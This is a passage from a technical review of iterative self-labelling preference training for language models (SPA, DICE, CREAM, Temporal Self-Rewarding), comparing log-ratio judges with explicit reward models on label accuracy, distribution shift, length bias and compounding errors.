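| Iterative DPO, own reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Iterative DPO, own reward model with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 |

Three rounds of training on fresh responses judged by UltraRM-13B gave a lower AlpacaEval 2 win rate than DPO on existing pairs. Dong and colleagues found that UltraRM-13B favoured long responses more strongly than their reward model did, and the model trained with it wrote answers about 14% longer. The length penalty made answers 42% shorter and raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 6.8 points, but lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7.0. Arena-Hard had no correction for length in these tests, so part of that drop may reflect its evaluator's preference for long answers.

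The two external judges without a penalty differ by 10.6 length-controlled points, about seven times the lead of SPA's log-ratio judge over PairRM in the second-round comparison. Beating PairRM is therefore weak evidence that self-judgement would beat a reward model like Dong and colleagues'. Their study didn't include a self-judging run, and SPA's Llama-3 results can't replace one because SPA started from a different model.

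## Distribution mismatch: the argument and its tests

Kim and colleagues conjecture that SPA's lead over PairRM comes from distribution mismatch, but they don't report how accurate either judge's labels were. Other researchers have compared the label accuracy of log-ratio scores and explicit reward models. They kept both judges fixed, so their comparisons don't show whether updating a log-ratio judge helps.

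### From changing responses to worse labels

The argument has five steps:

1. A judge learns from a particular collection of responses and is most reliable on similar ones.
2. Each training round changes what the language model writes, so its responses move away from that collection.
3. PairRM never changes, so its labels become less accurate from round to round.
4. SPA's judge in each round is the model that wrote the responses, which has just trained on the previous round's responses. Its labels should lose less accuracy.
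5. More accurate labels train a better model, so SPA's lead should grow.

Kim and colleagues cite two results in support. The two judges did about equally well in the first round, and SPA did better in the second. When both judges labelled responses from the same π_1, the log-ratio score also beat PairRM, even with the previous iterate as its reference, though only by 0.16 points after length correction.

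SPA's answers became about three times as long, but this alone doesn't show that PairRM's labels got worse, since a judge could be just as accurate on long answers as on short ones.

PairRM's training data included UltraFeedback, the source of SPA's prompts, so any mismatch must lie in the responses. According to Lin and colleagues, several language models wrote UltraFeedback's responses. SPA's seed pairs come from the same dataset, so in the first self-labelled round π_0 also had to judge responses unlike those it had learned from. SPA's judge is more familiar than PairRM with the responses it labels only from the second round on, when π_1 has trained on responses that π_0 wrote.

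### What updating can add

The labels on those responses came from π_0, not from people. This limits what π_1 can learn from them. Zhang and colleagues cite the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, to make a similar point about relabelling data with a learned preference model: processing data cannot add information to it. In SPA, information about human preferences passes along this chain:

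human preferences → seed labels → π_0 → labels on new responses → π_1

Let P stand for the preferences, and let I be mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With π_init held fixed,

I(P; π_1) ≤ I(P; π_0) ≤ I(P; seed labels)

The new prompts in each round don't change this, because they come without human preference labels. Updating the judge therefore trains it on new responses but adds no outside evidence about which are better. If π_0 scores confident answers too highly, π_1 trains on labels with the same bias.

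Although the inequality limits information, a judge's accuracy can still improve. A judge may use only part of the information in its training labels, and further training can help it use more. Random labelling errors can also partly cancel out. For example, the 8-billion-parameter prompted judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* came to agree with GPT-4 slightly more often after training only on responses it had graded itself. So SPA's judge could improve without new outside labels, but updating it doesn't guarantee that. Kim and colleagues themselves warn that SPA's labels may be wrong because of distribution shift or because the judge has not learned preferences well enough.

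Unlike SPA's judge, PairRM is not trained on the new responses, but it learned from about 500,000 outside comparisons. SPA's judge would be more accurate only if the unfamiliar responses lowered PairRM's accuracy by more than its much larger training set raised it.

### Why the growing lead is weak evidence

One judge's lead over another can grow even if neither judge's accuracy changes, because each round starts from the model the last one produced. If one judge's labels add three points to the win rate every round and another's add one, the gap is two points after one round, four after two and six after three, even without distribution mismatch.

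The size of the rounds adds to this effect. SPA's second self-labelled round had two and a half times as many training steps as its first, so a constant difference in label quality would have had more effect in the second round.

The third round doesn't fit the argument well. It was the largest, and by then the responses should have been even less like PairRM's training data. Yet SPA's length-controlled lead shrank from about 4.3 points to 3.5, assuming that the strongest two-round baseline Kim and colleagues mention is PairRM. The change is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign of a growing mismatch.

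### Accuracy on newly written responses

Chen and colleagues compared labels directly. They sampled 500 pairs from the dataset that DICE built in Zephyr's first round, had GPT-4o choose the better response in each, and counted how often three judges made the same choice. The judges were Zephyr's log-ratio score; an explicit reward model that they trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs, starting from the same supervised model as Zephyr; and ERM-555k, an external reward model trained on 555,000 pairs. The intervals in the table follow from the sample size.

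| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio score | 69.8 | 65.8–73.8 |
| Explicit reward model, same training pairs | 62.4 | 58.2–66.6 |
| ERM-555k | 65.6 | 61.4–69.8 |

If the judges' errors were independent, the difference between two of these figures would have a standard error of about 3.0 points. The log-ratio score's 7.4-point lead over the same-data model is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 4.2-point lead over ERM-555k is 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller, because all three judges labelled the same pairs and likely tended to get the same ones right.

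The result covers only one round, so it can't show drift. At that stage, Zephyr had trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs as the explicit model and had not yet trained on any of its own responses. The updating in SPA's argument therefore can't explain the log-ratio score's advantage, if that advantage is real.

The choice of pairs may have helped the log-ratio score. DICE builds its dataset from the responses that this score, after a length penalty, ranks best and worst out of 16. The 500 pairs therefore seem to be ones whose responses differed clearly in log-ratio score, while the other two judges' scores played no part in the selection. In Yang and colleagues' test, the log-ratio score's agreement with PairRM was about eight points higher on its widest-margin pairs than on its narrowest. That difference is about as large as the score's lead over the same-data reward model. Random pairs,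 or pairs selected separately using each judge's scores, would have made a fairer test.

Zhang and colleagues ran a test of the latter kind. They generated between 2 and 16 responses to each test prompt from Anthropic's dialogue dataset and had each judge pick the best and the worst. Both judges used Pythia models and had learned from the same pairs. The gold reward model, standing in for human annotators, determined the correct answers. The explicit judge picked correctly more often than the log-ratio score for every number of responses, and its predicted probabilities on validation pairs were also closer to the gold model's. They present these results as graphs, without the numbers.

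This design removes the selection problem, since each judge makes its own choice. But the gold model and the explicit judge both use a scoring head, so the gold model may favour that judge here, as it may in the win rates.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect less error from an explicit judge. Suppose that a learner chooses among a finite set F of possible preference functions, that the true one is in the set, and that there are n training pairs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared Hellinger distance (a measure of the difference between predicted and true preference probabilities) is at most

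2 log(|F|/δ) / n

where |F| is the number of functions in the set. The log-ratio score can represent a richer set of functions than a scoring head on the same network, so its limit may be higher. But a higher limit doesn't mean a larger error in practice, and real networks don't choose from a finite list. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the comparison may not hold for judges of different sizes. It therefore doesn't tell us whether PairRM, with 0.4 billion parameters, should be more accurate than a log-ratio score from Mistral-7B.

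### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

If responses drift, the choice of judge depends on how much accuracy each kind loses on data unlike its training pairs. Lin and colleagues measured this for three instruction-tuned models. They trained both kinds of judge on one dataset, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The table shows the explicit judge's accuracy advantage in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

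| Starting model | Training data | Lead on held-out pairs | Lead on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Chatbot Arena | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemma-2B | Anthropic dialogues | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Chatbot Arena | −2.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Anthropic dialogues | −3.6 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Chatbot Arena | −2.3 | 2.0 |
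| Mistral-7B | Anthropic dialogues | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | −0.1 | 2.8 |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the average difference between the two judges was close to zero. On other datasets, the explicit judge led in all nine cases, by 2.8 points on average. Some of these leads are within the variation between runs, but their consistent direction is good evidence that a fixed log-ratio judge generalises slightly worse. In the detailed results for Gemma-2B, the log-ratio judge did better in 4 of 15 comparisons on individual datasets, though never by more than 1.3 points.

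The other datasets had different prompts and responses, whereas SPA's prompts all came from UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues therefore ran another test that changed only the responses. They trained Gemma-2B judges on UltraFeedback, had two Llama-3-8B models answer its validation prompts, and used GPT-4 to label the new response pairs. One model was Meta's instruction-tuned version, and the other had been trained with iterative DPO. The explicit judge was again more accurate.

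Of the accuracy tests, this one comes closest to step 3 of the mismatch argument, because it includes responses from a model that iterative preference training had already changed. The result suggests that keeping a judge fixed harms a log-ratio score more than it harms an explicit reward model. However, the judge had not written the responses, and Lin and colleagues did not test an updated judge.

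Razin and colleagues tested judges separately on two kinds of unfamiliar data, one with a shift in wording and the other with a shift in subject. They trained both kinds of judge on UltraFeedback, starting from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish to shift the wording, and used mathematics and code for the shift in subject. They then repeated the experiment with judges trained on the mathematics dataset RewardMATH, using another set of mathematics problems as the shift in wording.

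| Training data | Test | Explicit (%) | Log-ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | changed wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | changed subject | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | changed wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | changed subject | 50.5 | 51.7 |

When the wording changed, the explicit judge did better in both experiments, and the log-ratio judge trained on mathematics did barely better than guessing. When the subject changed, the log-ratio judge did better by almost ten points after training on UltraFeedback. Mismatch also hurts the explicit judge, which lost 8.7 points when only the wording of the UltraFeedback answers changed.

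The two studies differ on some results. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Razin and colleagues found a gap of 10.6 points, while Lin and colleagues found gaps of 2.7, 2.6 and −0.1. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, which tests mathematics and code, Lin and colleagues' Gemma-2B judges trained on UltraFeedback reached 83.0% with a scoring head and 71.7% with the log-ratio score. This is the reverse of Razin and colleagues' result for a change of subject. Different starting models and training settings may explain these differences. The advantage of explicit judges under changed wording is therefore better established than any general rule about changes of subject.

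### Why the log-ratio score is sensitive to wording

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by working out how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other response, y. They simplify the problem by assuming that training changes only the output layer. The network's internal representation of each text, a list of numbers h, then stays fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change in score is

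Δr(y) = η g ⟨h(y), h(y_w) − h(y_l)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and g is a positive number that is larger when the current scores favour the wrong response. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point in a similar direction. The score of y therefore rises if its representation is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. Since texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, the update also tends to raise the scores of paraphrases of the preferred response and lower those of paraphrases of the rejected one.

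For the log-ratio score, the change is a sum over all pairs of token positions in the two responses. Each term contains an inner product of representations, but also a factor ρ that depends on the tokens themselves. For a token a in y and a token b in the preferred response,

ρ = 1[a = b] − p(a | context of b) − p(b | context of a) + Σ_v p(v | context of a) p(v | context of b)

where 1[a = b] is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

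Suppose that in both contexts the next word is "yes" with probability 0.5, "sure" with probability 0.4 and "well" with probability 0.1. The last term is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If the preferred response continues with "yes", a new response that also continues with "yes" gets ρ = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42 at this position, which raises its score. A new response that continues with "sure" gets ρ = 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48, which lowers its score even though the meaning is the same. This happens because making "yes" more likely makes "sure" less likely.

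Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for responses of one token. With fixed representations, the log-ratio judge does no better than chance at ordering any two responses absent from its training pairs, because training never changes the difference between their scores. An explicit reward model can order them correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

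An experiment with longer responses and no fixed representations gave a similar result. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed, marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of judge learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit judge was still right every time, while the log-ratio judge was right about 2% of the time. A judge that had learned nothing would have been right half the time, so training had pushed the scores of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

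Real preference data has far more varied wording than eight handwritten responses, which is probably why the effect is much smaller on UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues also tested two other possible causes of the gap, but it remained when they removed the reference model from the log-ratio score and when they trained the explicit model on its representations of partial responses as well as complete ones. They also tested a prompted judge trained to answer whether a response is good, with the probability of "Yes" as the score, and report that their main conclusions about explicit reward models hold for it too. Such a judge may therefore be more accurate than a log-ratio score on responses with new wording.

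### Reconciling the accuracy results

| Study | Who wrote the responses | Source of correct answers | More accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | the log-ratio judge itself | GPT-4o | log-ratio |
| Zhang and colleagues | a language model, not named | gold reward model | explicit |
| Lin and colleagues | mostly other models | people or GPT-4 | explicit on unfamiliar data |
| Razin and colleagues | existing datasets, some reworded | dataset labels | explicit, except on changed subject |

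Chen and colleagues and Lin and colleagues started from the same supervised Mistral-7B model and trained both kinds of judge on versions of UltraFeedback, but their results disagree. Chen and colleagues found the log-ratio score 7.4 points ahead of the explicit judge on Zephyr's responses. Lin and colleagues found the two judges level on UltraFeedback's own responses and the explicit judge 2.8 points ahead on other datasets. The starting model can't explain this disagreement. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the responses, in how pairs were selected and in how the judges were trained.

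Which model wrote the responses could matter because the log-ratio score is sensitive to wording. DPO makes a model more likely to use wording like that of the preferred responses, so its own responses may share more tokens with its training pairs than another model's responses do. This overlap would give the log-ratio score an advantage on its own model's responses, even in the first round. This argument is an inference from Razin and colleagues' analysis, and they didn't test it.

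Pair selection and training settings are simpler explanations for the log-ratio judge's advantage. The pairs from DICE seem to favour that judge, as explained above. Chen and colleagues also trained their explicit reward model with a software library's recommended settings, while Lin and colleagues tuned the settings for both judges. A weakly trained explicit model would make the log-ratio score look better by comparison. Repeating Chen and colleagues' comparison on randomly chosen pairs, with a tuned reward model, would show how much of the 7.4-point advantage remains.

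The sensitivity to wording also affects SPA's argument for updating the judge. A judge that depends on particular tokens can benefit more from training on the newest responses than one that depends on meaning. Updating might therefore matter much more for a log-ratio score than for an explicit reward model. That would fit the win rates, where the log-ratio score beat an explicit judge only when it was updated every round. But the judge itself still labels the responses with new wording, so it may learn to score that wording wrongly and with high confidence.

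### Retraining the reward model between rounds

If a fixed reward model does lose accuracy, developers can retrain it. After each round, they would sample responses from the latest version of the language model, obtain outside labels for some of the pairs, and retrain the reward model on the old and new pairs. The updated reward model would then label the rest. Lin and colleagues list several proposed remedies, including training the reward model on responses from the current language model, combining several reward models, and adding adversarial examples to the training data.

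Training a reward model takes modest compute. Lin and colleagues needed about 12 GPU-hours to train a 2-billion-parameter model on roughly 100,000 pairs, and 36 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training the log-ratio judge took about twice as long, because DPO made two passes over the data. The outside labels are the main expense. Developers could avoid it by having the reward model label the new pairs itself, but then the data processing inequality would apply to it as it does to SPA.

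A fair comparison would give both judges the same new labels, since DPO can train on them too. Kim and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all kept their explicit reward model fixed after initial training, so their results provide little evidence of how a log-ratio score compares with a reward model that developers keep up to date.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

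The direct test is to compare each judge's labels with human labels on the same responses in each round. Researchers would save π_0, π_1 and π_2 from one training run, sample two responses from each model to a common set of new prompts, and have people label the pairs without knowing which model wrote them. The pairs would have to be random, so that no judge benefits from having chosen them. Since training can exploit a judge's particular errors, they would ideally repeat the test with models from a run that used PairRM's labels.

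Five judges should label every pair:

- the log-ratio score of π_0, kept fixed
- the log-ratio score of the latest iterate, also with π_init as its reference
- PairRM
- an explicit reward model trained on the same 2,000 seed pairs and kept fixed
- the same explicit model, retrained each round with new outside labels

Comparing the fixed and updated log-ratio scores would isolate the effect of updating. Comparing the fixed log-ratio score with the fixed seed-trained reward model would isolate the effect of the scoring head. Comparing that reward model with PairRM would show the effect of PairRM's much larger training set, although the two models would also differ in size.

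If Kim and colleagues are right, PairRM should become less accurate on responses from later iterations, and the updated log-ratio score should lose less accuracy than the fixed one. If PairRM's accuracy stays level, mismatch can't explain SPA's lead. If the fixed and updated log-ratio scores lose the same amount of accuracy, updating on labels the model made itself does not protect against mismatch.

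The test would need far more than 500 pairs. If two judges disagree on 40% of pairs, detecting a three-point difference in accuracy with 80% probability takes about 3,500 pairs. Detecting that this gap has grown by three points between rounds takes about 7,000 pairs in each round, because both gaps have sampling error. Three sets of responses would require 21,000 human labels, more than ten times as many as SPA's seed set. A strong language model could label most of the pairs more cheaply, and a human-labelled sample could be used to check whether its labels are biased towards one kind of judge.

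## Errors that build up over rounds, and ways to limit them

When a model labels its own training pairs, a wrong label trains the model to write worse responses and trains the next judge to score such responses higher. Researchers have tested softening doubtful labels, correcting for length, mixing in trusted pairs, and changing which models write the responses in a pair. Most of these remedies raise scores, but it is often unclear from the ablations whether more accurate labels are the reason.

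### How a wrong label trains the next judge

Suppose π_0 writes a good response and a slightly worse one to the same prompt, and its log-ratio score favours the worse one by 1 before multiplication by β. At β = 0.1, that is a preference of 52%, but the label records only the winner, so training treats the worse response as certainly better. If training then raises the worse response's log-probability by 10 relative to the good one's, the log-ratio score of π_1 against π_init favours it by 11, a preference of 75%. The judge's preference has become much stronger without any new evidence of what people prefer.

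The next round uses new responses, so π_1 rarely labels the same pair again, but the error can spread to similar responses. If the worse response won because of its confident tone, π_1 will probably use that tone more often and score it higher. Wang and colleagues suspect that this build-up explains why the gains from self-labelling fade after a few rounds in models with about 7 billion parameters. They blame labels that force a choice between two responses of similar quality.

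Random errors partly cancel out, but errors with a common cause do not, and length is the best-documented common cause. Chen and colleagues describe how a bias towards length compounds over rounds. The original annotators tend to favour longer answers, so the judge learns to do the same. Training then makes long answers more probable, and the next round starts from longer responses. In SPA's third round, the raw win rate rose while the length-controlled rate fell. This may be a sign of the same process, although both changes are small enough to be chance.

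### CREAM: comparing two iterates

CREAM, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, uses disagreement between successive models as a sign of unreliable labels. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model writes five responses to each prompt.
2. The program ranks them by log-ratio score with the current model as judge, then ranks them again with the previous model as judge. The reference is the model from before supervised fine-tuning.
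3. For each prompt, the program computes the share of response pairs that the two rankings put in the same order. Five responses form ten pairs, so agreement on seven of them gives 0.7.
4. The average of these shares over all prompts is the consistency rate, C.
5. The model trains on the best and worst responses in the current model's ranking, y⁺ and y⁻, with this loss:

L = C · L_DPO(y⁺ preferred) + (1 − C) · L_DPO(y⁻ preferred)

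The loss is lowest when the model's predicted preference for y⁺ equals C. With C = 0.75, training stops raising the preference at 75%, whereas an ordinary label keeps pushing it towards 100%. Wang and colleagues prove that softening labels this way is equivalent to using the DPO loss plus a penalty on confident preferences.

Because C is an average over all prompts, CREAM applies the same softening to every pair in a round. The softening is stronger when the two models disagree often, but it doesn't depend on whether they disagree about a particular pair.

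In the first round, the previous model is also the reference, so CREAM ranks responses by that model's likelihood alone. The current model's score subtracts that log-likelihood, which makes the two rankings disagree more, whatever the quality of the responses. Wang and colleagues report an average C of 0.39 for this round on Llama-3 and call it acceptable. But below 0.5, the loss gives more weight to the reversed label, and the proof of equivalence covers only values from 0.5 to 1. Another table in the paper gives 0.73 for CREAM's first two models, so it is unclear which value they used in training. If it was 0.39, the first round's gain can't have come from learning the judge's preferences.

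### CREAM's results by round

The prompts came from the Open Assistant dataset and from five tests of science, everyday and social knowledge, and mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on those five tests. The self-labelling baseline uses the log-ratio score with unsoftened labels.

| Model and labels | Supervised model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
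| Llama-3, own labels | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |
| Llama-3, external judge | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 | – | – | – |
| Llama-2, own labels | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 | – | – | – |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 | – | – | – |
| Llama-2, external judge | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 | – | – | – |

With unsoftened labels, Llama-3's average score fell by more than 12 points between the first and fifth rounds, while CREAM's stayed above its first-round level. Each average has a standard error of roughly half a point, so random variation in the test questions can't explain the 14-point gap between them in the fifth round. Each round used about 9,600 prompts from a pool of 21,000, so the later rounds must have repeated prompts. This may have contributed to the decline with unsoftened labels, but CREAM also trained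 on repeated prompts and barely declined.

The external judge combined a reward model, InternLM2, with the correct answers from the tests' training data, so its labels were unusually good. Its best score was about the same as CREAM's on Llama-3 but almost nine points higher on Llama-2. CREAM kept Llama-2 from getting worse but improved it by only 1.16 points. When the starting model is weak, having good labels helps much more than limiting the harm from bad ones.

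Even with the external judge, Llama-3 lost a point in the second round, mostly because its accuracy in mathematics fell from 80.82% to 76.04%. A decline in later rounds therefore does not prove that the labels were wrong.

Wang and colleagues also tested simpler ways of making training more cautious. These are the averages after two rounds:

| Method | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsoftened labels | 80.71 | 40.08 |
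| Penalty on the gap between the two responses' probability ratios | 81.81 | 48.08 |
| Softened labels, with C set by hand | 81.29 | 49.95 |
| CREAM | 83.37 | 50.51 |

On Llama-2, setting C by hand gave almost all of the benefit, so comparing rankings added little. On Llama-3, comparing rankings seems to have added about two points. Other alternatives on Llama-3 did no better than the hand-set value. Reducing the weight of the DPO loss to a quarter gave 81.32, and averaging the scores of three judges trained at different learning rates gave 81.34.

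### An external model as the second judge

CREAM could also compare the current model's ranking with that of an external judge. Wang and colleagues tried this for one round, using the same external judge as before. Averaging their five test results gives:

| Second judge | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 81.72 | 48.83 |
| External judge | 81.58 | 50.16 |

As a second judge, the previous model was just as useful as the external judge for Llama-3. For Llama-2, the external judge was 1.33 points better, which suggests an advantage but could be chance. Llama-2 reached 58.86 when the external judge chose the labels itself. A second judge affects only C, so it can make training more cautious but can't correct any labels. A good external judge is therefore better used to label the pairs.

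Agreement between successive models is also a doubtful measure of accuracy. Each model is a lightly retrained copy of the previous one, so the two are likely to share mistakes. Agreement (C) on Llama-3 rose to 0.92 in the second round, yet the judges' ranking accuracy never exceeded 70%. When C is that high, the labels are barely softened, no matter how many are wrong.

### What CREAM's convergence theorem proves

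Wang and colleagues prove that self-labelling converges, using two inequalities. Let L(θ, z) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on labels z. Choosing the labels that best fit the current model can't raise the loss, and neither can training the model on those labels:

L(θ_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) ≤ L(θ_t, z_{t+1}) ≤ L(θ_t, z_t)

The loss can't fall below zero, so it must approach some limit. The theorem shows that the model and its labels come to fit each other, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, because the argument doesn't involve human preferences. For example, a judge that always picked the longer response, paired with a model that learned to agree, would satisfy both inequalities and could drive the loss close to zero.

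The proof also treats the loss as one fixed function. In practice, each round trains on new responses from the latest model, which changes the function, and the proof does not rule out a rise in the loss when that happens.

### SPA: softening the least confident labels

In SPA's self-refinement, as Kim and colleagues describe it, the program computes the probability that each pair's labelled winner is better. It then softens the labels of the 10% of pairs with the lowest probabilities, putting a weight of 0.9 on the winner and 0.1 on the loser. Softening begins after the first fifth of each round's training steps.

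The model in training starts as a copy of the judge that assigned the labels, so it may be confident about the same mistakes. SPA therefore estimates confidence with an imaginary model that has moved further in the direction of the current round's training. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. SPA combines the logits of the model in training, h_θ, with those of the training reference, h_ref:

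h̃ = (1 + λ) h_θ − λ h_ref

If training has raised a token's logit from 2.0 to 2.4 and λ is 0.5, the extrapolated logit is 2.6. Kim and colleagues set λ to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in successive rounds. The method needs almost no extra computation, because the DPO loss already requires both sets of logits.

The formula has a less obvious consequence for length. The extrapolated log ratio of a response is

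(1 + λ) log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − Σ_t log Z_t

where Z_t is the factor that makes the extrapolated probabilities at position t sum to 1. Multiplying every log ratio by 1 + λ would leave the same pairs in the bottom tenth, so extrapolation can change the selection only through the Z terms. Each log Z_t is zero or positive, so their sum tends to be greater for longer responses. SPA should therefore be more likely to doubt a label when the preferred response is the longer one. This follows from the algebra, and Kim and colleagues didn't test it.

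The ablation compares models after three rounds on AlpacaEval 2:

| Version of SPA | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No self-refinement | 14.41 | 19.91 |
| Softening without extrapolation | 14.70 | 19.94 |
| Softening with extrapolation | 15.39 | 21.13 |

Kim and colleagues call the full improvement significant, but 0.98 length-controlled points is well within the 2.61-point spread between their three seed sets. The raw gain of 1.22 points is also smaller than the standard error from using only 805 test prompts. A small effect would be unsurprising, since softening moves 10% of the weight on 10% of the labels, or 1% of the total. Softening also probably misses most errors, because it applies only to the least confident 10% of labels. If 30% of a judge's labels are wrong, at least two thirds of the wrong ones must be outside that group.

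### DICE: a length penalty and trusted pairs

DICE corrects for length when it labels the pairs. Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty from each response's log-ratio score:

score(x, y) = β log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − α|y|

Here |y| is the response's length in characters. A random search finds the α for which the preferred and rejected responses have the most similar average lengths. For Zephyr's first round, α was 0.023, so a response 100 characters longer than another needed a log-ratio score at least 2.3 higher to be preferred. With this penalty, the preferred responses were on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones, instead of 1,031 longer.

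This method needs no test results to set α, but it assumes that good answers are no longer than bad ones on average, which is nearly true of UltraFeedback's own pairs. If the longer answer is better for most prompts, equalising the average lengths creates errors in the opposite direction.

Chen and colleagues tested three penalties, each with and without replaying outside-labelled pairs from the original dataset. The results are for Zephyr after one round on AlpacaEval 2:

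| Replayed share | α | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.32 | 15.37 | 2,570 |
| None | 0.023 | 18.88 | 19.31 | 2,109 |
| None | 0.046 | 14.40 | 9.08 | 876 |
| Half | 0 | 15.92 | 19.08 | 2,600 |
| Half | 0.023 | 19.03 | 17.67 | 1,848 |
| Half | 0.046 | 14.91 | 10.80 | 1,185 |

Without replay, the chosen penalty raised even the raw win rate, although it shortened the answers and the evaluator tends to give longer ones higher scores. The answers therefore probably improved in other ways too. Doubling the penalty made them very short and removed most of the length-controlled gain.

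In the first round, replay added 2.60 length-controlled points without a length penalty, but only 0.15 with the chosen penalty. In that round, replay therefore mostly helped with labels that the penalty would have improved anyway. Zephyr benefited from replay mainly in the second round.

Repeated training on trusted pairs alone can also fail, however. When Chen and colleagues kept training Zephyr on the old outside-labelled pairs, its length-controlled rate rose from 12.69% to 13.40% in the first round, then collapsed to 4.96%. They suggest that the model overfitted and that the old responses had become too different from its own. Llama-3 did not collapse in the same test. Like the decline under an external judge in the CREAM experiment, Zephyr's result shows that repeated training can harm a model even when it never labels its own data.

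Even with the penalty and replay, Chen and colleagues report no continuous improvement in DICE beyond three rounds. They also warn that a poorly trained log-ratio judge can make the process collapse. The penalty and replay don't remove that risk, because the judge still labels at least half of the pairs.

### Temporal Self-Rewarding: pairs from different models

Self-labelling can also stall because the responses become too similar. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this on Llama-3.1-8B, which was prompted to judge its own responses. Over four rounds, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the chosen and rejected responses shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

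They argue that this makes the training signal vanish. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss, which sets the direction and size of each training step, is

−β (1 − σ(r̂)) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

where r̂ is the current difference between the two log-ratio scores. The part in square brackets is the change that would favour the chosen response, minus the change that would favour the rejected one. Wang and colleagues prove that its size is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. As the representations converge, they conclude, the gradient falls to zero and training collapses.

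A small distance guarantees a small gradient only if the constant, which depends on the pair, stays moderate. Razin and colleagues' analysis of wording gives a reason to doubt that it does. Raising the probability of "yes" while lowering that of "sure" requires a real change to the output layer, even when the two words mean the same in context, so two paraphrases can still produce a large gradient. The baseline's results don't show a collapse either, since its fourth round added 2.38 length-controlled points.

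A shrinking quality gap also makes labels less reliable. Suppose a judge orders a pair correctly with probability σ(d), where d is the difference in quality. If d falls from 2 to 2/9, the judge's accuracy falls from 88% to 56%.

The proposed remedy keeps the gap wide by taking responses from different stages of training. Each round has two phases:

1. The current model and the original supervised model each write seven responses to a prompt. The current model grades all 14. Its own best response becomes the chosen one, and the worst of the 14 becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
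2. The future model writes seven more responses, and the current model grades them. If the best of these beats the earlier chosen response, it takes that response's place. The current model then trains on the revised pairs, and the researchers discard the future model.

Wang and colleagues' method trains two models per round, so they compare two rounds of it with four of ordinary self-rewarding. On AlpacaEval 2, the supervised Llama-3.1-8B model had a length-controlled win rate of 8.73% and a raw win rate of 5.96%. GPT-4o was the evaluator, so these figures aren't comparable with those for SPA or DICE.

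| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 13.29 / 10.99 | 17.00 / 15.71 | 17.54 / 17.08 | 19.92 / 19.69 |
| Original model's responses added, no future model | 14.35 / 11.61 | 20.96 / 19.69 | 24.75 / 27.20 | 25.73 / 29.06 |
| Full method | 20.48 / 19.07 | 27.94 / 29.44 | – | – |

The full method's first-round figure is uncertain because the paper's ablation table gives 24.08% instead of 20.48%. In the final round, the original model's responses account for 5.81 of the 8.02 length-controlled points gained over self-rewarding, and for nearly all of the raw gain. In the first round, the current model is still the original one, so adding "old" responses only doubles the number of candidates. This is consistent with that round's small gain of 1.06 points and the larger gains once the two models differed.

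The method's best round also beat self-rewarding's best round on other models. The length-controlled rate rose from 21.53% to 34.01% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 25.48% to 30.58% for Mistral-7B. The increase was smaller for Llama-3.1-70B, from 35.57% to 38.70%, and only 0.04 points for Llama-3.2-3B.

Taking responses from different stages may make labels more accurate, because a later model's best response is usually better than the original model's worst. But the model being trained also learns from other differences between the two models' responses, including length. The full method's answers averaged 2,063 characters, compared with 1,882 for self-rewarding and 1,324 for the supervised model. The length-controlled gains suggest that length explains only part of the improvement.

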